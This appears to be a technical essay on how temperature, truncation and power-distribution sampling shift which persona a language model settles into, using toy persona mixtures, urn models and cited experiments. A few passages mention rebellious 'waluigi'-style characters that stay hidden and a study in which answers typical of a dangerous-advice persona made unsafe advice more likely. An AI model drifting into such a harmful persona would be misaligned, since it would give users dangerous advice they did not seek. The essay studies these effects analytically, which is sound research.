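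Top-k limits the number of words kept, so a persona with many possible words loses more of them. Nucleus sampling limits how much probability is discarded. With P = 0.9 it can remove at most a tenth of the total, so B's share can't exceed 0.40 / 0.90 = 44%, however varied A is. Min-p compares each word's probability with that of z. If A has ten words, they all pass the cutoff of 0.04. If it has a hundred, they all fail, and A disappears despite holding 60% of the speaker belief.

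The thesis therefore needs correcting, because samplers that boost probable tokens favour the persona whose individual tokens are most probable, and this is often a formulaic speaker rather than the most probable one. The drift formula for mild sharpening already allowed for this, since it depends on how probable a persona's words are and not directly on the persona's weight.

For temperature the trade-off has a simple form. Write α for 1/T. If persona k has N equally likely words that no other persona uses, its share of runs is proportional to

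wₖ^α / N^(α−1)

A wins much less often when it has more words to choose from. At T = 0.5, it would win 69% of runs with one fixed word, 53% with two possible words and 43% with three, so adding a second option is enough to push A below its original 60%.

When the personas are about equally varied, the one with more weight usually has the most probable tokens, and the original thesis holds. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) measured a similar effect with grammar in place of personas. Its prompts were sentence openings such as "The chef noticed the dessert", where the dessert can be what the chef noticed or the start of a new clause ("the dessert was burnt"). The models favored the first reading, and both nucleus sampling and a lower temperature strengthened that tendency. With P = 0.9 or T = 0.9, GPT-2's completions used the second reading only 24% of the time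 on average. The favored reading may also have been the more predictable one, since a full stop is enough to complete it, so the result doesn't separate the effect of greater weight from that of greater predictability.

### Sharpening tokens, texts or speakers

"Preferring what is likely" can mean three different operations, and they can favour different personas. Each has a strength α, where α = 1 means no change.

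Temperature sharpens tokens one at a time, with α = 1/T.

Sharpening whole texts, as in the comparison that followed Example 1, gives the power distribution:

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α, summing over all complete texts y

Finally, a sampler could sharpen the belief about who is speaking. It would replace each persona's weight wₖ with wₖ^α, rescale the weights, draw one persona, and generate text from that persona's usual distribution. This comes closest to what "reinforcing the dominant persona" suggests, but no ordinary sampler can do it without access to the persona weights.

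If both personas in the example write two words, and A picks evenly from its ten words each time, A has 100 possible texts, each with probability 0.6 / 100 = 0.006. B can only write "z z", with probability 0.40. With α = 2, sharpening whole texts gives B a score of 0.40² = 0.16 and A a score of 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036, so B's share is 98%. Temperature still gives B 82%, because the first word already identifies the speaker and the second word can't change B's share. Sharpening the personas' weights gives B 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 31%.

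| Words in the text | Each token sharpened | Whole text sharpened | Persona weights sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 31% |
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 31% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% | 31% |

The table shows B's share, which is 40% without sharpening. Only the last method increases A's share. Under the power distribution, every extra word divides A's score by ten, so the model almost never produces a long text by A instead of one by B.

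### Why low temperature is not the power distribution

To prove that sampling at temperature 1/α doesn't give the power distribution, Karan and Du compare the weights that the two methods assign to a candidate for the next token:

- temperature: (Σ p(text))^α
- power distribution: Σ p(text)^α

Both sums run over the texts that begin with the words so far plus the candidate token. If a token has only one possible continuation, the two expressions are equal. If its probability is spread over many continuations, the second is much smaller, because each small probability shrinks separately. The two methods can therefore give tokens different relative weights and produce different texts. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) traces the difference to the rescaling, which temperature repeats at every step.

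*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which texts are two tokens long and each token is either a or b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, and after b, it is equally likely to be a or b.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb | Texts starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
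| Temperature, T = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At the first token, temperature sampling uses only 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.4² = 0.16, which gives b a probability of 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.308. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the four full texts to get 0.2916, 0.0036, 0.04 and 0.04. The last two, which start with b, make up 0.08 / 0.3752 = 0.213 of the total. If a and b were the fixed opening words of two personas, temperature would have the same effect here as sharpening the persona weights. The power distribution would lower the probability of b's persona further because that persona is also less predictable after its opening word.

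Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact correction that turns one method into the other. The power distribution's probability for the next token x is proportional to

p(x)^α · ζ(x), where ζ(x) = Σ p(continuation | x)^α

In the example, ζ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.82 and 0.16 by 0.5 gives 0.2952 and 0.08, so b's share is again 0.213. Nothing follows the last token, so ζ is 1 for every candidate there and the methods agree, which is why both gave B 82% when the text was one word long.

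### The cost of being unpredictable

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, express the correction through the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread:

H_α(q) = ln(Σ q(z)^α) / (1 − α)

For N equally likely outcomes it equals ln N, and for a certain outcome it is zero. Take two candidate tokens a and b, and let q_a and q_b be the distributions over everything that could follow each one. The odds of a against b under the power distribution equal the odds under temperature multiplied by

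exp(−(α − 1) · [H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b)])

In the two-word version of the ten-word example, the second word has entropy ln 10 after one of A's words and zero after z. With α = 2 the factor is 1/10, so the odds of one particular A word against z are 0.0225 under temperature and 0.00225 under the power distribution.

The same reasoning gives each persona's total share. If no text could come from more than one persona, the power distribution gives persona k a share proportional to

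wₖ^α · exp(−(α − 1) · H_α(Pₖ))

where Pₖ is the persona's distribution over complete texts. A persona therefore pays for all of its variety, from the first word to the last. With temperature it pays only for variety up to the point where the text identifies the speaker. After that, temperature still makes the persona's wording less varied, but it can no longer hand the text to someone else.

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) proves that this difference can make the two methods disagree almost completely, even on two-token texts. In its construction, the less likely opening has one certain continuation, while the likelier opening has many equally likely ones. Suppose a varied persona is ten times as probable as a formulaic one, and each has its own fixed opening word. The formulaic persona always continues with the same second word, while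 the varied one chooses evenly among 10,000. At T = 0.5, the formulaic persona's share falls from 9% to 1%. Under the power distribution with α = 2, it rises to 99%.

Truncation also has a whole-text version. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares ordinary top-k and nucleus sampling, which rescale at every step, with global versions that remove the same tokens but rescale only once, over the complete texts that remain. In the ten-word example, with texts two words long and k = 5, ordinary top-k gives B 62.5%. The global version also counts the loss of half of A's second words, so A has 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 against B's 0.40, and B's share rises to 77%. Rescaling at every step distorts the model's distribution more than rescaling once, but in this case it leaves the varied persona with a larger share.

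### What practical power samplers do

Karan and Du proposed the power distribution as a way to improve reasoning without training. It can't be computed exactly because its denominator sums over every possible text. Their sampler approximates it by repeatedly rewriting part of a draft and using a probability rule to decide whether to keep each new version. With α = 4, the sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 49.6% to 74.8% on a set of competition problems. Low-temperature sampling reached 69.0%.

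Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. They found that the samplers mostly search for high-probability texts and that changing α makes little difference. To test the distribution itself, they trained models to match it. One instruction-tuned model scored 78.4% on the same kind of problems, up from 75.4% at low temperature, but a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so sharpening whole texts favours shorter ones. Karan and Du had seen no such collapse, and their sampler's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the unmodified model. Talwar and colleagues explain that approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they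 fail to converge.

An exact power sampler would favour terse personas as well as formulaic ones. The approximate samplers in use may favour terseness less, but they still select for text that the model can predict easily.

Reasoning tasks provide some evidence that a uniform group can beat a varied one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studies majority voting, where a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer is chosen. Many moderately probable lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer while a single very probable one leads to a wrong answer, as with A and B. Using eight responses per question, the paper compares an equal vote with one that weights each response as the power distribution would at α = 4. The weighted vote scored lower in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 34.1%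 to 15.7%.

In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the correct answer's average share of the probability rose from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer's share rose more, so the correct answer went from leading by 0.132 to trailing by 0.072. The comparison is between groups of answers rather than characters, and Yang and colleagues reweighted existing responses instead of generating new ones. Still, the probabilities come from real models, so the mechanism doesn't depend on artificial vocabularies.

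An equal vote could also approximate the sharpening of persona weights. Someone would generate several texts with unbiased sampling, sort them by speaker and keep one from the largest group. In the ten-word example, A would be the majority speaker among nine texts 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single text. The method requires a reliable way to recognise the speaker, and generating nine texts takes nine times as much computation as generating one.

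Training can also build whole-text sharpening into the model. Tomihari and Sato show that if training rewards a model for producing texts to which it already assigns high probability, and penalises it for moving away from its original distribution, the ideal result is exactly a power distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained models towards this target and estimated how much the training had sharpened them. In one series of runs, the exponent reached 2.02, where an exponent of 1 would mean no sharpening. Sampling from such a model at T = 1 is unbiased with respect to the new model, but it would already favour predictable speakers compared with the original.

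### Personas with the same likely words

In the examples so far, probable tokens have identified the speaker. But many pairs of personas share their common words and differ only in rare ones. Two doctors, for example, might write the same plain prose except for an occasional term from their own specialties. Sharpening can then delay lock-in, because it makes those rare terms less likely to be sampled.

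Suppose speaker A has weight 0.6 and speaker B has weight 0.4. Both write the token x 50% of the time and y 40% of the time. The remaining 10% of the time, A writes r and B writes s. Seeing x or y doesn't change the weights, but a single r or s identifies the speaker. With unbiased sampling, the first r or s appears after ten tokens on average, and it identifies A in 60% of runs.

At T = 0.5 the squared probabilities are 0.25 for x, 0.16 for y, 0.0036 for r and 0.0016 for s. The chance of a marker falls from 10% to 1.25% per token, so lock-in takes 80 tokens on average instead of ten. The dominant persona, A, now wins 0.0036 / 0.0052 = 69% of the time instead of 60%, the same as if the sampler had squared the persona weights.

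Top-k sampling with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 remove both markers. The text then contains only words that both personas would use, and the speaker belief stays at 60% to 40% however long the text becomes.

### Personas that reveal themselves late

Two characters may write identically for a long stretch and then diverge. Until they diverge, the sampler cannot change their weights, because each token has the same probability under both. The effect of temperature depends on how varied each character is at the point where they diverge. If the essayist and the form letter shared a first paragraph and then chose their next words as in the ten-word example, B would still win 82% of runs at T = 0.5.

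The harder case is a persona that could reveal itself at any token but rarely does. Suppose B now has weight 0.9 and A has 0.1. A always writes the common token c. B writes c 95% of the time and a marker m the other 5%. The probability that the first token is m is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

With unbiased sampling, m eventually appears in 90% of runs, as B's weight implies. At T = 0.5 it appears in only about 7%. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.95 never draws it, because c already holds 0.955 of the probability. Sharpening whole texts with α = 2 would leave m in fewer than one in a thousand texts of 100 tokens. So a persona that holds nine-tenths of the speaker belief can almost vanish from the sampled text, because its most likely behaviour at each step is the same as its rival's.

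As in Example 2, the marker's absence is evidence against B. Each c multiplies B's odds by 0.95, so A becomes the dominant persona after 43 of them. The rebellious characters in the waluigi essay are similar. If the one line that would reveal such a character is improbable at every point where it could appear, low temperature and truncation make it less likely to appear at all.

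## Traits whose strength is learned from the text itself

The personas so far have had fixed habits. The reporter in the hill example writes "clear" 62% of the time, however long the text is. But a reader can also infer from the text how strong a speaker's habits are. If three of the first ten replies contain jokes, a good predictor should give each later reply roughly a one-in-three chance of containing one, and every further joke raises that estimate. Sharpening can then make the character itself more extreme as the text goes on.

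### Unbiased sampling as an urn

Suppose the speaker either jokes or replies plainly at each opportunity, and the model starts as if the text already contained 6 jokes and 4 plain replies. It gives a joke a probability of 6/10. If the sampler draws a joke, the counts become 7 and 4, and the probability of a joke at the next opportunity rises to 7/11. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for a speaker with a constant but unknown joke rate θ, if the prior on θ is the Beta(6,4) distribution, with density proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)³. The mixture of speakers then has one persona for every rate between 0 and 1.

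This process is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that a predictor of this kind follows the urn exactly and that a prompt adds to the counts. A prompt with 3 jokes and 7 plain replies would change counts of 6 jokes and 4 plain replies to 9 and 11. This describes an ideal predictor, which a trained network may not match closely.

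The order of the draws does not affect their probability. The sequence joke, joke, plain has probability 6/10 × 7/11 × 4/12, and plain, joke, joke has probability 4/10 × 6/11 × 7/12. Both are 12.7%. By de Finetti's result, generating text this way is equivalent to drawing one joke rate from Beta(6,4) at the start and keeping to it. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the corresponding theorem that the share of each colour converges in every run, but to a limit that varies between runs according to the Beta distribution.

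About nine runs in ten settle on a joke rate between 35% and 83%. Fewer than one in a hundred settle above 90%, and the average is 60%, as follows from the martingale result. Unbiased sampling still ends with one persona, as it does with a fixed list of personas, but here that persona is nearly always a speaker who jokes only some of the time.

### Temperature decides between monopoly and balance

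If the counts are R jokes and B plain replies, a sampler at temperature T draws a joke with probability

q(joke) = R^(1/T) / (R^(1/T) + B^(1/T))

With counts of 6 and 4, the probability of choosing the more frequent option is 69% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use an urn with the same rule to simulate agents agreeing on words. They state that one colour takes over if the exponent is above 1, while the colours approach equal numbers if it is below 1. Since the exponent is 1/T, the boundary is at T = 1, which corresponds to the ordinary Pólya urn.

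Below the boundary, one outcome eventually takes every draw. The speaker either jokes at every opportunity from some point on or never jokes again. This follows from a theorem by the statistician Herman Rubin, which Pemantle describes. Let f(n) be the weight that the sampler gives an outcome with count n. If the sum

1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + …

is finite, then one outcome takes all but finitely many draws, and each outcome has some chance of being the one. If the sum is infinite, both outcomes keep occurring forever.

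The proof replaces the urn with two independent alarm clocks, one for each outcome. When an outcome has count n, its clock waits an exponentially distributed random time with mean 1/f(n), then rings and raises the count by one. The chance that a given clock rings next is proportional to its f(n), so the order of the rings reproduces the order of the draws. If the mean waits add up to a finite total, each clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. The two clocks almost never reach infinitely many rings at the same moment. When the first one does, the other has rung only a finite number of times, so from some point on all the rings come from the first clock.

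With f(n) = n^(1/T), the sum of 1/f(n) is finite when T is below 1, so one outcome eventually dies out. At T = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so both outcomes keep occurring. For the starting counts of 6 and 4 at T = 0.5, the race between the clocks gives jokes an 87.5% chance of taking over, and in the other 12.5% of runs the jokes stop. The long-run average share of jokes rises from 60% to 87.5%, but no single run keeps a mixture.

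Above T = 1, the shares drift towards 50%, whether a speaker begins by joking 60% of the time or 5%. High temperature therefore erodes the trait instead of preserving the variety that the model predicts.

Rubin's condition depends on how quickly the weight grows with the count, so a constant bonus has a different effect from sharpening. If a developer multiplies the weight of jokes by 1.1 at every step, the share of jokes still tends to 100%. But plain replies never stop appearing, though they appear less and less often, because the weights grow only in proportion to the counts. Franchini distinguishes this kind of dominance from permanent fixation.

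### How long monopoly takes

These are results about endless text, and close to the boundary they say little about text of ordinary length. Franchini gives an equation for the path that the share x follows in a large urn:

dx / d(ln n) = q(x) − x

where n is the total count and q(x) is the probability that the sampler draws a joke when the share of jokes is x. Near an even split, the lead over 50% grows in proportion to n^(1/T − 1). The table shows how much n must grow to double a small lead, and how many choices it takes to go from 6 jokes in 10 to a share of 90%.

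| Temperature | Growth in n that doubles a small lead | Choices to go from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 times | about 67 million |
| 0.7 | 5 times | about 900 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 100 |

The calculation ignores chance, and with only ten balls in the urn, individual runs will vary widely around these figures. Still, text sampled at T = 0.9 would be almost impossible to tell apart from Pólya's urn, even though the theorem guarantees an eventual monopoly. At T = 0.5, exaggeration could appear within a long conversation. Each choice is an opportunity to joke, so if one comes up every 50 tokens, a hundred choices take about 5,000 tokens.

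### Truncation locks only the extreme runs

With only two outcomes, a run under nucleus sampling is an ordinary Pólya urn while both shares are below the threshold P. Once one share reaches P, the sampler drops the other outcome, and every later draw adds to the lead.

Starting from counts of 6 and 4 with P = 0.9, the quickest route to lock-in is 30 jokes in a row, which brings the counts to 36 and 4 and happens in about 0.15% of runs. About 1.6% of runs lock by any route, compared with about 17% for P = 0.8 and 0.1% for P = 0.95. All other runs keep whatever mixture they settle on, so nucleus sampling barely changes the average for a trait of middling strength.

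Rare traits are much easier to suppress. Take a speaker who swears at 3% of opportunities, with starting counts of 3 and 97. At P = 0.95, polite replies already exceed the threshold, so truncation rules out swearing from the first draw and the speaker never swears. As with the rare persona in Example 2, the absence of swearing then counts as evidence, and after 900 polite replies the model's estimate of the swearing rate has fallen from 3% to 0.3%. At T = 0.7 without truncation, the first draw would be a swear word 0.7% of the time.

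With two possible outcomes, min-p at m = 0.1 drops one when the other is more than ten times as probable, so it acts like a nucleus threshold of about 91%. Combining settings makes lock-in easier. If the software applies T = 0.5 before a nucleus of 0.9, a share of 75% is enough, because that temperature squares the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, which is a share of 90%.

### Chains of learners

Within a single text, one set of counts keeps growing. The feedback changes when each run's output becomes the next run's input and each reader sees only the latest batch. Cognitive scientists call this arrangement iterated learning and study it mainly to explain how languages change across generations. Each learner hears some utterances, infers a language, and produces the utterances that the next learner hears.

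Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up when every learner uses Bayes' rule and starts from the same prior. The prior is the probability a learner assigns to each language before hearing anything. They compared learners who choose a language at random, weighted by their updated beliefs, with learners who always choose the most probable one.

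When each learner in a chain draws a language at random from its updated beliefs, the distribution of languages returns to the prior. If a speaker's language is distributed according to the prior, the utterances are distributed exactly as the next learner expects. Averaged over those utterances, the next learner's language also follows the prior, by the same cancellation that keeps a persona's expected weight constant under unbiased sampling. The first speaker's influence fades at each step because every learner brings in the prior again, provided that learners can get from any language to any other, through errors or through utterances that fit both.

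Their example shows the effect of choosing the most probable language. It has two languages that differ in which objects prompt the cry "Gavagai!". The prior gives language 1 a probability of 0.6. The correct response is the same in both languages for half of all objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Each learner sees one object and one response.

When the response fits both languages equally, a learner who draws at random picks language 1 with probability 0.6, but a learner who maximises always picks it. When the object does distinguish the languages, the maximising learner follows the response. A speaker of language 2 is therefore followed by a speaker of language 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The reverse change needs a mistake on a distinguishing object, which has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In the long run, the share of language 1 is

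0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025) = 95%

compared with 60% for learners who draw at random. The result would also be 95% if the prior were 0.51 or 0.9, because the prior only has to break ties.

Maximising doesn't always exaggerate the prior, though. If the languages agreed on only 1% of objects, the same calculation would give language 1 a share of 55%, which is less than its prior. Ties would then be rare, and mistakes would move speakers in both directions about equally often. The exaggeration comes from ambiguous evidence, which the maximising learner always resolves in favour of the same language.

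The effect can be very large when there are many alternatives. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled 256 possible languages, each assigning four meanings to four classes. Their prior slightly favoured regular languages. The four languages that put every meaning in the same class had a combined 2.3% of the prior probability. In chains of maximising learners, their share rose to 58% when each learner saw ten examples and to 84% when each saw only three, because the prior has more influence when there is less evidence.

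These learners sharpen their belief about the whole language and then speak it normally, apart from the occasional error. This corresponds to sharpening the persona weights, which an ordinary sampler can't do. Low temperature would have the same effect only if the model output its inference as a single token and something else then acted on it.

### Experiments with language models

Experiments with chains of language models have come close to that arrangement. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in another hundred. A program then generated ten new flips using the predicted rate of heads and put the result in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps and chose T = 1 to match the assumption that learners sample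 from their updated beliefs.

The estimates drifted until most were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as GPT-4's prior about coins and noted that chains of human participants had produced a similar pattern.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation, in which the model uses no prior and simply repeats the observed proportion, answering 70 whenever it sees 7 heads in 10. The number of heads would still vary by chance from one batch to the next, and once a batch had 0 or 10 heads, every later batch would be the same. The average of x(1 − x), where x is the share of heads, would shrink by a tenth at each step, reaching 28% of its starting value after 12 steps. Most chains would therefore be near 0 or 10 heads by the time the experiment stopped.

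The two explanations differ in how the starting value affects the outcome. It has no lasting effect on a chain that returns to a prior, but a chain that repeats proportions ends at all heads with a probability equal to its initial share of heads. Cui and Yu varied the starting value for six models, again at T = 1.

| Model | Where the coin-flip chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, in proportion to the starting value |
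| GPT-4o | All heads, from any start |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tails, from any start |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around one half, from any start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low values, from any start |

GPT-4o mini's results are what we would expect from a model that repeats the proportion of heads it is given. Its chains lock in without amplification, since the average share of heads across chains stays where it started. GPT-4o seems to have done nearly the same, except that it avoided predicting zero heads. Its chains could therefore move away from zero heads but not from all heads, so they all finished at all heads. Cui and Yu point out that this result does not mean GPT-4o believes coins always land heads.

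In a second task, the models estimated how long a man of a given age would live, and a program picked the next age at random from within the predicted lifespan. All the models reached similar distributions whatever the starting age. The same model can therefore repeat the evidence in one task and rely on a prior in another.

These results weaken the claim that sampling at T = 1 amounts to drawing from a belief. A post-trained model can give almost all its probability to one answer, so its samples barely vary even at T = 1. A chain that collapses therefore doesn't prove that the sampler sharpened the distribution. Both studies tested numerical estimates by models from 2024 or earlier, with a program producing the data between steps. Neither measured how a model's estimate of a trait responds to that trait in its own writing.

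### What the urn leaves out

Pólya's urn keeps every ball, but a model's context is finite. Suppose the context holds only the last 100 choices, while the starting counts of 6 and 4, which come from training, always remain. At T = 1, the share of jokes no longer settles. Because the probability of a sequence in Pólya's urn doesn't depend on its order, any 100 consecutive choices have the same distribution as the first 100, and over a very long text the share drifts across the whole range that separate runs would cover. One long text therefore behaves like a chain of learners who draw at random.

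The window also keeps jokes from permanently shutting out plain replies at low temperature. Even after 100 jokes in a row, the counts are only 106 and 4, so at T = 0.5 a plain reply still appears about once in 700 choices. Nucleus sampling with P = 0.9 does stay locked, because jokes hold 96% of the probability and the sampler never draws anything else. But if the window held fewer than 30 choices, no run of jokes could bring their share to 90%, and nucleus sampling would never lock.

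A user can add evidence that the sampler didn't select. If 20 plain replies from the user replace 20 of the 100 jokes in the window, the counts become 86 for jokes and 24 for plain replies. The chance of a plain reply at T = 0.5 rises from 0.14% to 7%, and nucleus sampling at P = 0.9 allows plain replies again. This assumes that the language model treats the user's sentences as evidence about the same speaker, which it may not. An instruction to stop joking could have a much larger effect, but the urn model can't represent instructions.

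Lipowska and Lipowski studied a related kind of disruption by occasionally replacing an agent with a new one with no accumulated preferences. Without replacement, agents on a grid got stuck using different words in different neighbourhoods. With replacement, they could change, and the population moved towards a common word. Fresh input can therefore break a settled habit without increasing overall variety.

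The boundary at T = 1 assumes that the model's odds match the ratio of the counts. If they instead match that ratio raised to a power κ, the sampler uses the exponent κ/T, and the boundary moves to T = κ. A model with κ = 0.8 underweights differences in the counts, so one outcome would take over only below T = 0.8. With κ = 1.2, one outcome would take over even under unbiased sampling at T = 1. Repetition loops suggest that some models do copy their own wording this strongly.

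Other small errors can also remove the random mixtures at T = 1. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds a few balls of the opposite colour. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the shares eventually reach one half. But the urn would have to grow by a factor of about 2⁵⁰⁰ to halve the initial lead, so no real text could be long enough to show the difference. An error in κ matters much sooner. At κ = 1.2 and T = 1, a small lead doubles each time the total count grows 32-fold.

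## Whether real models read their own words as evidence about the speaker

The feedback argument assumes that a model updates its belief about the speaker from sampled words as if the speaker had chosen them. A trained network might update too much or too little, or it might detect sampled text and give it less weight.

### Coin flips that continue themselves

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property directly. They gave a model the results of up to 100 coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, with a note that the flips were independent and the coin's bias unknown. The model then generated more flips, and each was added to the text before it generated the next. If the property holds, the average share of 1s over 200 continuations should be the same in the first half of the continuation as in the second. They compared the difference between the halves with what an exact Bayesian model would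 produce by chance. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier.

When the continuation was half as long as the data, most models passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception among the larger ones. Failures became more common when it was twice as long. At ten times the length, tested only on the two open models, the share of 1s kept climbing. Most models also failed on short continuations of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words.

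Small errors may add up. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.5%, that is 12% after 25 steps and 92% after 500. Whatever the cause, a model's average belief can drift even without sharpening. An experiment on low temperature therefore needs to use the same model's measured drift at T = 1 as its baseline, because that drift may not be zero as the theory predicts.

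The models also weren't told which flips were their own. GPT-4's interface labels who wrote each part of a conversation, so Falck and colleagues put every generated flip back into the user's message. This tests Bayesian inference cleanly, but leaves open whether a model treats words differently when the text marks them as its own. A coin's bias is also much simpler to infer than a character.

### Picking up a character from the text

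A small experiment in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) bears more directly on speakers. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars while playing a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant. G. then ran the same answers through the model under a plain assistant prompt and recorded each token's surprise, −ln p. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt. By token 80, the gap had narrowed considerably.

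A Bayesian reader shifting weight from the Assistant to the pirate would show the same pattern. But the curve is a running average from the first token, so it doesn't show exactly when the predictions changed. The model might also have picked up the pirate's vocabulary without inferring anything about a speaker.

In G.'s main experiment, 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare, each wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles at T = 0.7. The model then took on each persona in turn, as well as its unmodified Assistant character, and judged whether it had written each summary. For every persona's summaries, that same persona was the most likely of the 23 evaluators to answer "Me", at an average rate of 0.78.

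When the Assistant was the evaluator, one strong predictor of how often it claimed authorship was a gap in entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), is the surprise a model expects from the next token, so it is high when the prediction is spread out. For each persona's summaries, G. took the model's average entropy when it read them as the Assistant and subtracted its average entropy when it read them as the persona that wrote them. Across the 22 writers, this gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's rate of claiming authorship. The distance between the writer and the Assistant in the model's internal activity had a slightly stronger correlation, −0.88.

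The entropy formula failed for distinctive evaluators such as the pirate and the dragon. Their answers depended more on how much lower their entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text, regardless of who wrote it. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well overall.

G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test, in which the model compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this". Bayes' rule takes this form when there are only two candidates, because each token x adds ln p_pirate(x) − ln p_Assistant(x) to the log odds of the pirate. If this interpretation is right, a post-trained model's belief about who is speaking may be more like the two-persona case in Example 1 than a mixture of hundreds of personas.

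G. searched for the circuit responsible but did not find it, and calls the interpretation speculative. Entropy is also only a proxy for the likelihood of the words actually written. The model has very low entropy on famous passages it has memorised, yet it correctly denies writing them.

Two other experiments tested whether answers to questions carry information about a character. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) put one person's questionnaire answers in the prompt, had nine models predict that person's answers on other scales, and compared the resulting correlations between traits with those found in people. The average error was 0.293 when both traits came from the questionnaire in the prompt and 0.284 when they did not. If the models were copying answers from the prompt, the first error would have been clearly smaller, so they seem to infer traits, though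 only roughly, given the size of the errors. Because the answers came from someone else, the result is little evidence about how a model reacts to its own words.

Radmard (2025) used the model's own answers in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*. A prompt gave the model either a safe persona or one that offers dangerous advice in a single area, such as sport. After some questions in that area, the model gave yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" Radmard then built a new conversation containing only nonsense questions and answers. With Mistral Small 24B, unsafe advice was usually more probable after answers typical of the dangerous persona than after random answers to the same questions.

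This is close to the evidence required for the feedback argument, but Radmard strengthened the signal by choosing the questions that best separated the personas and the answer that each persona relatively favoured. When Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes-or-no answers but left the dangerous advice in place, the answers pushed Mistral towards safer behaviour, the opposite of the expected effect. Radmard suggests that the unexplained advice had put the model into a defensive persona. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were inconsistent. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post for insufficient quality, and I would not rely much on it alone.

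### Replies that carry the model's name

In a chat, labels mark which turns came from the model. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examines how those turns affect later ones. A judge model reviewed 729 replies that GPT-5.2 gave in 150 real conversations and found that 104 of the replies (14.3%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to a task or storyline that the user had changed, but it also reused faulty code and repeated false facts.

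Huang and colleagues then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies in the three most common categories. None of the 96 new replies had the original problem. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in the text. Regenerating the replies with the original history in place would show how many of the errors disappear by chance.

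Older GPT-4 models had written the earlier replies in the dataset, but GPT-5.2 built on them anyway. In one case where the replies were filler, it apologised for its own earlier "garbage text". A label seems to be enough for the model to continue from words it didn't write, much as the updating premise assumes. However, the model mainly carried over content, and the category that includes habits of style had only six cases. Each model also ran at a single sampling setting, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of temperature.

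Post-trained models react differently to text they wrote themselves. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five such models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of OLMo 3 32B showed no gap on its own text, but the gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, at first only in the Assistant's turns.

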